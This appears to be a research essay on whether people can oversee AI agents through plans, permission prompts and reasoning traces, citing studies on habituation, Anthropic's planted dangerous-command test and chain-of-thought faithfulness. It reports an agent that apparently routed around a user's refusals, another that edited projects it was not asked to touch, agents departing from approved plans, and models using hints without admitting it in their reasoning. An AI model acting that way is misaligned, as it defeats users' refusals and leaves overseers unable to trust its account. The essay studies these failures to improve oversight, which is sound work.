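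The style of the text may matter as well. Privacy policies are dull and rarely try to convince anyone that a decision is correct, whereas a trace often reads like an argument for its answer. A fluent explanation of why the traveller needs a room on 12 May could make the wrong date look right. A trace may also draw attention away from what is missing. Film studios sometimes release a film without first showing it to critics, usually because they expect bad reviews. Audiences ought to be suspicious, but such films initially do better than films that critics have panned. Similarly, someone reading a tidy list of three hotels may not wonder about the ones the agent never considered.

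Disclosures by AI agents also reach fewer people. Every passer-by can see a restaurant's grade, and anyone can compare one bank's lending with another's, but a permission prompt usually appears on one person's screen and concerns one task. Journalists, rivals and inspectors don't normally see it, so disclosure mostly can't help people who don't read it unless someone collects and compares what many agents do. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, the German law professor Busch proposes that agents could read sellers' long disclosures and pick out what matters to each consumer. He acknowledges that consumers would then depend on the quality of their agent. Using software or auditors to check the agent itself is a separate safeguard, and doesn't require the user to read anything.

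### Four predictions

If the lessons of disclosure research carry over to AI agents, we should expect users to leave long reasoning traces and logs mostly unread. Researchers can test this by measuring how many users open them and how long they stay, compared with the time needed to read the text. Reading rates well above those for software licences would not refute the prediction, because users have more reason to care about what an agent is doing. The prediction would be wrong if people routinely read long traces in full, or if length made little difference to how much they read.

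A second prediction is that users will pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them (habituation). A rising approval rate would be weak evidence for this, because users may have learned that the agent seldom makes mistakes. A better test would place harmful requests among a user's first prompts and among much later ones. If users habituate, they should catch a smaller share of the later harmful requests. The prediction is wrong if they catch the later ones just as reliably without wrongly refusing more safe requests.

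Reading an agent's trace should also raise users' confidence more than their accuracy. Patients are often satisfied with explanations they barely remember, and Weil and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate risks when they feel in control, as when riding a bicycle. An agent that shows its work and offers a stop button might well make users feel in control. Researchers can test this prediction by giving some reviewers an answer with its trace and others the answer alone, then asking both groups how likely the answer is to be correct. The prediction holds if the trace makes people surer of wrong answers without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

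The more hopeful prediction is that short displays shown when the user has to make a decision will work better than long ones. A user should be more likely to notice a wrong hotel date in a payment prompt than in the middle of a log. A fair test would need to count both false alarms and errors that the short display leaves out. For example, a prompt that shows only the price and date wouldn't reveal that the room is non-refundable.

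## Does approving a plan give users control over what follows?

Of all the displays, a plan is the one that users have most reason to read.

### How plan approval works

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, has an unusually well-documented version of plan approval (Mozannar, Bansal et al., *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user types a request, and a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a list of steps in ordinary English. The user can edit the steps directly, type a comment, ask for a new draft or accept the plan. The agent doesn't start work until the user accepts.

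From then on the Orchestrator works in a loop. In each round it judges whether the current step is finished, what should happen next, and whether the plan still makes sense. If it decides the plan needs to change, it drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. The user can therefore review a revision only when the Orchestrator decides the plan needs one.

Mozannar and colleagues hoped that planning together would clear up misunderstandings with little effort and let users contribute what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can correct the plan in a few words. They also expected that users who had approved a plan could watch the work less closely, which is safe only if users catch bad plans and the agent follows the plan they approved.

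### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on whether users catch bad plans. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, so no real money moved. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct.

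Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Another could check each action as the agent proposed it, then approve, comment on or replace it. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
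| Currency exchange | Two trades in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Missing step | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | Surplus step | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan significantly improved results in only one task, the currency exchange, and even there most people failed. The agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix this, users had to split the step in two.

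Editing significantly reduced performance on the alarm task, because the plan was already right and changes could only make it worse. The researchers also rated every plan out of five, and the average fell slightly when users could edit, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them.

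Checking the agent's actions helped most on the Japan trip task, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users who could step in did so often enough to raise the success rate noticeably, though more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip. Averaged over all six tasks, the group with the most control did barely better than the group with none, and the difference was not statistically significant. Being involved also took more mental effort and left users less confident.

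He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The answers from people who couldn't edit the plans are easiest to interpret because they all judged the same plans. On average, about 13% of them distrusted the flawed plans, and about 13% distrusted the correct ones. If distrust counts as flagging a plan, they detected flawed plans no better than chance (d′ was about zero). The comparison is rough because the flawed and correct plans were for different tasks, but the flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, where people had more reason to be suspicious. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust any more accurate.

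He and his colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible. They were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. Anyone who checked the currency plan against the request would have found both trades, with the right amounts. The repair plan ended with a seemingly helpful step for sending the user the reservation number, but the agent had no tool for that step, and in the example run it submitted the repair request twice. To spot either problem, participants needed some understanding of how the agent turned steps into actions. Knowing about currency or televisions didn't help. Participants did have a tutorial on the one-action rule. One of them admitted leaving the plans mostly unchanged because "they looked fine".

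The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old by 2026 standards, and a current agent would be unlikely to lose a trade because of how the plan was numbered. The participants also used fictional accounts, with a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and people may read more carefully when the money is theirs. Still, better models don't obviously make it easier to spot the flaws in a plausible plan, and their mistakes may be subtler.

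### What a rejected plan means

Data from a real product look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic infers from this that people scrutinise plans more. At least, Claude Code's users are not approving plans automatically, which fits the expectation that people will engage with a short document about their own goal.

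But rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary part of writing one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar tool in which the user either approves the plan or sends it back with feedback. If people use Claude Code in this way, and keep sending plans back until they are happy, then

0.39 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.64

so they reject about two drafts for every three they accept. That is a normal amount of redrafting. A developer who sends a plan back to ask for an extra test has probably read it, but may not have found anything wrong with it.

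The comparison with permission requests is also uneven, because most of those requests are for routine commands that users have no reason to reject, while a first plan is a guess at what the user wants. Anthropic published the two figures while arguing that an automatic reviewer should replace most permission prompts, so it had a reason to stress the contrast.

The bigger problem is that neither rejection rates nor approval rates show whether users rejected the bad plans. Finding out would require planting flaws in plans and counting how many of them users catch. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts, but reports none for plans.

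In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for five writing tasks, together with drafts based on those plans. The researchers had planted flaws in three of the plans. One contained an unsound step, one lacked an essential step, and one was padded with irrelevant steps. Participants gave less accurate feedback on these three than on the two sound plans, so they were more likely to miss a flaw than to report one in a sound plan.

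Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions. They accepted flawed work least often, but the difference from people who answered no questions was not statistically significant. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the effect on accuracy went in the opposite direction in both comparisons, so neither result is reliable.

Participants also saw the finished draft with the plan, so the study doesn't closely match approving a plan before the AI carries it out. When Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other people do some of the tasks, five concentrated on the draft and only four began with the plan. He and colleagues' experiment with flawed plans is still the closest thing to a direct test, and people did badly in it.

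### Planning with the agent

Experienced developers say they do more than approve or reject an agent's plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. They described drafting plans with their agents over several rounds, asking why the agent proposes two classes where one might do, breaking the work into small pieces that they can test separately, and sometimes writing the crucial code themselves.

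Planning with an agent helps developers because a design is easier to change than finished code, and small pieces are easier to review. It also settles decisions that the agent might otherwise make inconsistently. One developer learned this after agents made an important technical choice in one part of a project and a different one hours later. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that drafting a plan with the agent exposed hidden assumptions and gave them a clear understanding of how the software should work. In Passi and Singh's terms, planning gave them knowledge, most of which a user misses by only clicking "accept" on a finished plan.

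The hard part is knowing how much to specify. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that, but a good programmer would have realised that the length of the stop should be adjustable.

These are skilled people's accounts of their own habits, and they don't establish that those habits improve their software. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plans on outcomes the most pressing open question. Joint planning may be easier in one respect for someone booking a holiday, since they know best what they want.

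Planning also changed what developers did afterwards. Those in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents work, and several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said they looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* said good plans let them leave agents running for days. They were doing what Mozannar and colleagues had hoped users could do, and were relying on the agent to follow the plan.

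### Where agents depart from the plan

Agents often don't follow the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the fix. Nothing forced the agent to obey it. Liu and colleagues scored obedience as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

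Coverage is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has skipped both phases that involve testing. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Compliance varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least overall. On a harder set of bugs, average compliance was 13% lower. Agents generally fixed more bugs when they followed the standard plan, and reminding them of it every five steps helped. However, adding sensible extra phases sometimes made the results worse, so users can't assume that adding a sensible check will improve a plan. These plans came from the agents' built-in instructions and no user had approved them, but it isn't obvious why a user's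 approval would make an agent more likely to comply.

An agent can also follow the plan and still get the details wrong. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of 717 runs that began with a top-rated plan produced the wrong result. In about half of those, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in at least one detail incorrectly, such as the itinerary for Japan. Current agents would surely fail less often, but *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common error in its preliminary study was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it carried out, which nobody could catch by reading a plan.

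Other problems come from choices that the plan never mentions. Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for tasks such as working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. The agent assumed that one user didn't live in Washington State. A plan with a step for looking up ticket prices would have seemed adequate, and the user would have had to think of residency unprompted.

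Users also change their minds once they see results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists users' "subjective and changing correctness criteria" among the main difficulties in checking an agent's work. Most of the people who tried Magentic-UI edited plans beforehand to add their preferences, and most also made changes while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea" of what to do. Asking for approval of every change doesn't fully solve this, because some users found it excessive to approve a revision they had just requested.

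### What the user has agreed to

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon accepts a plan to search two named websites, choose flights and a central hotel, and book both for under $1,500. The traveller has agreed to the plan's stated goal, general method and limits. They have also agreed to let the agent make the ordinary choices that the plan obviously leaves open, such as which of two similar hotels to book, so they have little reason to complain if they would have preferred the other one.

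Users who approve a travel plan have not agreed to a hotel room for the wrong night, because that is a mistake in carrying out the plan. Nor have they agreed to let the agent use a third website when the first two fail, unless it asks again. A non-refundable fare is harder to classify. Someone who books flights often would expect the question to come up and could have ruled such fares out, but a first-time traveller may not know they exist. Approving the same plan therefore covers more for one user than for another, and the agent can't tell which kind of user it has.

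*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start. That would help with misunderstandings the traveller can recognise at the outset. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that stops to ask about an unresolved choice with serious consequences before it takes any step that depends on the answer. With the fare, the agent would ask once it has found a flight and has confirmed that the ticket is non-refundable.

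## Do people check the actions they are asked to approve?

When an agent asks a traveller to approve a non-refundable fare, the question protects them only if they read it before clicking "yes". Phones and web browsers showed people similar prompts long before agents existed, so there is good evidence of how people respond. They mostly ignored the permission lists on early Android phones but usually obeyed browser warnings about dangerous websites.

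### Phone permissions

In 2011, an Android phone listed the permissions an app required just before the user installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others find and install a coupon app on their own phones while talking through what they were doing. The researchers didn't reveal that they worked on security. Of the 24 people they counted, 4 (about 17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked the last time they installed an app.

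Reading the permissions wouldn't have helped most of them much. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what certain permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, since people had to tick every correct option and no wrong ones, but many of the mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked people to read the permissions of an app they already used and say whether it could send text messages. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

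More than half of the survey respondents (57%) claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. But only 5 of 25 interviewees could describe a case when asked for details, and 2 of those 5 understood hardly any of the permissions on their own phones. Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the attentive minority, who could warn everyone else by writing bad reviews, but that only works for requests that many people see.

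### Browser warnings

The evidence on browsers is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The warnings filled the page and discouraged users from continuing. Firefox users continued past only 7.2% of warnings about malicious software and 9.1% of warnings about phishing, where a fake site tries to steal passwords. Chrome users continued past 23.2% and 18.0%. Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so the refusal rate of 77% to 93% is close to a detection rate, and a high one. But the browser had already detected the danger, so users only had to decide whether to believe the warning.

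People ignored warnings more often when the warnings were less reliable. Both browsers also warned users when they couldn't confirm a site's identity, which can mean an attack but often means that someone has set up a server badly. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of these certificate warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%. Part of the gap may exist because Firefox normally remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so each return to the same badly configured site would raise Chrome's figure.

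The repetition may also have worn down Chrome users' attention. They clicked through the most common certificate error more often than the rarer ones, and faster. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Users opened the explanation on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

The malware warnings probably worked because they were rare and nearly always right. Android showed its permission list for about 90% of apps, most of them presumably harmless. An agent's permission prompts are much more like the Android list, because they appear whenever an action is of a type that needs permission, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

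### How attention wears off

Habituation has a physical basis. When Anderson, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings in a brain scanner, activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply. It also fell for ordinary software screens, but less. The researchers concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain treats things it has seen before, not because they are lazy or careless. A follow-up study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), found a large drop after only the second exposure.

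Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since people may need less effort to recognise a familiar warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore tested behaviour as well in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They had students install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers ran but claimed to have no connection with. The store listed each app's permissions before the download. Students had to pass a quiz on four permissions that they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with those permissions.

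The 102 students who took part for at least half of the three weeks saw about five permission warnings per weekday. Students whose warnings always looked the same turned down 87% of risky apps at the start but only 55% by the end. The share fell less, to 76%, among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Habituation is the likeliest explanation for the decline. Ignorance can't explain it, because the students knew exactly what to look for. Some may have relaxed because nothing bad had happened to their phones, but at the end of the study they still rated the risky permissions as very concerning, at 6 out of 7 on average. They became habituated at a rate of requests that a busy agent could exceed within minutes.

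Breaks from warnings help a little. In a separate five-day experiment with 15 people in a scanner, Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more. Someone who uses an agent to book one trip a month should therefore check its requests more carefully than a developer who answers prompts all day.

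### What approval rates leave out

Developers who use Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, reported that users approved 93% of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, which Anthropic took to suggest that many users were clicking reflexively.

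That may well be true, but careful and careless users can have the same approval rate when most requests are safe. The rise from 93% to 97% isn't conclusive either, because newer models may have made fewer bad requests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and requests.

The approval rate also leaves out people who have arranged not to see prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let a whole class of commands run without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Some of these users may have taken sensible precautions first, such as running the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but they have given up reviewing individual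 actions.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic had to plant one. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

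Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each proposed action before it runs, and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
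|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to get past both the tester and the reviewer, the two together would have stopped

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, and 943 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%.

Adding a person to the reviewer would therefore have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the ones it missed. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too. The half-point estimate also assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with the reviewer in place. They might have relaxed, knowing that something else was checking, or they might have done better if the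 reviewer had handled the routine prompts and left them only a few doubtful ones.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the pattern we would expect from habituation, and the proportional fall is steeper than the one Vance and colleagues found over three weeks. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

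Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). For a rough idea, suppose that they wrongly refused 3% of safe commands, the same as the overall refusal rate in real use. Then

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8,

compared with about 3.5 for the careful user in the earlier example of 1,000 requests. With a detection rate of 5%, d′ would drop to about 0.2, which is close to guessing. If testers also refused fewer safe commands as the session went on, the decline in sensitivity would be smaller, and part of the change would be a growing readiness to say yes.

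### How far to trust the 13.6%

The figure is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. Akhawe and Felt describe two older laboratory studies of certificate warnings that show how much this kind of setting can matter. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task. In the other, 53% of 57 people continued past a warning while logging in to a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did.

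On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be harder to see. Even if developers caught dangerous commands in their own work at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve 59% of them.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it chose the commands and which comparisons to report, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, Willison (2026), a software developer who predicted that coding agents would cause a security disaster in 2026, found it easy to believe that people do badly when they have to click "OK" every few steps. He also pointed out that the reviewer missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on the reviewer for everything either, and still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves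 for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The experiment covered only coding, where prompts are frequent and often technical. Our traveller might see a single payment prompt for the whole trip to Lisbon, with a price and dates that anyone can read. Because it is rare and easy to read, that prompt is more like a browser's malware warning. Unlike those warnings, though, it is usually harmless, so the traveller has less reason to expect a problem. I would guess that people check such a prompt better than the testers checked theirs, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

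### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on 18 interviews with software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (answers could overlap). In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

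These answers are self-reported, and claims of careful reading deserve the same suspicion here as they do with privacy policies. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. The respondents were volunteers, and many may have had strong feelings about the subject. But people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so admissions of it are more believable than claims of being careful, and the true share who have become less careful may well be higher than a third.

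Respondents said they pay more attention to riskier requests, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges on the computer, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Several interviewees were more cautious at work than on personal projects, but one interviewee described approving requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

Saving your attention for risky requests is sensible, since nobody could concentrate fully through hundreds of routine commands, but it only works if you notice that a request is risky. In Anthropic's test, the dangerous command arrived in an ordinary permission prompt, so a tester who had stopped reading the prompts would have had no cue to start again. Vance and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier online experiment, in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before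 its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Coding prompts may not be unusual in this respect. *Let the Agent Do It?* also mentions an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

### What happens after the click

Even when users are right to refuse a request, the refusal may not stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to fix a bug, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals.

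This is one person's account, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. An agent that can't use one method is generally supposed to look for another, and users often want it to. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Suppose the traveller refuses to let the agent search their email for a passport number, and the agent finds a scan of the passport in a cloud folder instead. That solves the problem if the traveller objected only to the agent reading their email, but if they didn't want it to have the passport number at all, refusing didn't prevent that.

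An approval can likewise allow more than the user intended. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit but which the user had never asked it to change.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that agents let users specify what a refusal covers, because a plain "deny" button leaves this unclear. A user could then forbid an agent from opening one password file, or from attempting anything that requires the password.

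## Does reading an AI's reasoning help users catch its errors?

When an agent carries on after a user refuses its request, the user needs to know what it is trying instead. The reasoning trace could show this, because the model writes it while working. In the passport example, the model might mention the scan in the cloud folder there before the agent opens the file. But most leading products don't show users the trace itself.

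### Most users see a summary

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven AI providers showed in their apps as of March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace, also called the chain of thought, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary. Anthropic tells developers who build on its models that the reasoning text they receive is "never the raw chain of thought", and they can choose to receive none.

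Some agents show even less. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the Italian version of a developer guide, warns that an agent may appear silent to users for minutes at a time. It advises developers to check first that their software is receiving the model's short notes on what it has just found and what it will do next, because these notes are blank by default.

A summary is much quicker to read than a trace with hundreds of steps, but the user can't compare it with the original to see what is missing. Most experiments on how people read reasoning have used raw traces or specially written ones, so they are an imperfect guide to leading products. The experiments also gave participants the reasoning to read, whereas 42.1% of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing an agent's reasoning.

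### Eight science problems

One experiment did include summaries. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge the AI model DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

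Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the others also saw either the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
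| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

"False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong. Since half of the answers were wrong, the figure for the trace is

54.0 ÷ (75.0 + 54.0) ≈ 41.9%.

The false trust rate depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If 95% of the answers had been correct and people had behaved the same way, the rate would have fallen to about 4%, even though people would not have caught a larger share of the errors. The rate is useful for comparing groups within the experiment, but it doesn't measure the share of errors people catch.

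In Palod and colleagues' table, seeing a reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although they write in the introduction that traces significantly increased it.

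According to the paper, only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But if we count rejecting a wrong answer as a detection and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2 for people who saw only the answer, 0.5 for those who saw both sets of arguments, and 0.6 for those who saw the trace. By this measure, the trace helped at least as much as the two sets of arguments. The paper's claim of no improvement fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

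However, the study is too small to settle the matter either way. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements (25 people judging four answers each). For right answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the trace and the answer alone is

1.96 × √[(0.750 × 0.250 + 0.604 × 0.396) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points, and the observed difference of 14.6 points only just exceeds it. The true margin is probably wider, because one person's judgements are likely to resemble each other. With several displays to compare, there was also a fair chance that one would look good by luck.

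For wrong answers, the margin is about 14 points, so the trace could have made people noticeably better or worse at catching errors without the study detecting it. The 7-point drop with arguments for and against is also well within the margin. It makes the idea worth testing again but doesn't establish that it works. A safer conclusion is that people did badly whatever they saw, rejecting between 42% and 53% of the wrong answers, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin.

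Palod and colleagues may still be right about persuasion. They cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

People's opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to their value. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided argument (83.0%), even though the model that wrote it hadn't produced the answer, and least often for the actual trace (56.5%).

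When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and the paper's figures imply they accepted about 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and their judgements were more accurate. A confusing trace may have been a sign that the model was struggling. But some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

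### What readers miss

People find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a moral situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning to skip an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

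People flagged 69.0% of the traces with contradictions and 66.3% of those with inventions, but only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean traces. The d′ score, which accounts for these false alarms in measuring how well people told flawed traces from clean ones, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.7 for omissions.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a clean trace. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the reader missed it and also rated their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system highly. That was about twice the rate for contradictions (14.5%) and inventions (13.0%).

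Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the traces, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in some and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People flagged 47.0% of the neutrally worded traces but only 40.5% of the confident ones. They flagged about 58% of the flawed traces on average, so these figures appear to include clean traces, and part of the drop may be a fall in false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions. People didn't report trusting the confident traces more, which suggests that they were unaware of the influence or that the tone affected only how closely they checked.

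Readers may have reasonably missed some of the omissions, because people often fill in a step that seems too obvious to state. Moral questions are also an unusual test, since people can disagree about the verdict. Still, it makes sense that omissions are harder to find than contradictions, because the reader has to know what should have been there instead of just comparing two statements. AI reviewers had the same difficulty. One reviewer, run repeatedly on the same traces, identified every contradiction but only 28.4% of omissions. In another test, a reviewer prompted specifically to look for omissions caught 90% of them, but it also flagged half of the clean traces.

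Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models. This is bad for oversight because omissions are harder to notice than errors visible in the trace. If an agent's trace shows a flight landing in Lisbon on 13 May and a hotel booking starting on the 12th, an attentive traveller has a good chance of seeing the problem. But if the agent compares three hotels on price and location and never mentions cancellation, the traveller has to think of cancellation unprompted.

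### When the trace leaves out the real reason

A trace can also omit what produced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects the cause of the answer, and they often test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models frequently used hints without mentioning them.

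*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test across several families of reasoning models. An AI judge rated 69.7% of the traces faithful. A second method, based partly on matching keywords, rated 82.6% faithful, which still leaves about one trace in six that failed. The two methods' results differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

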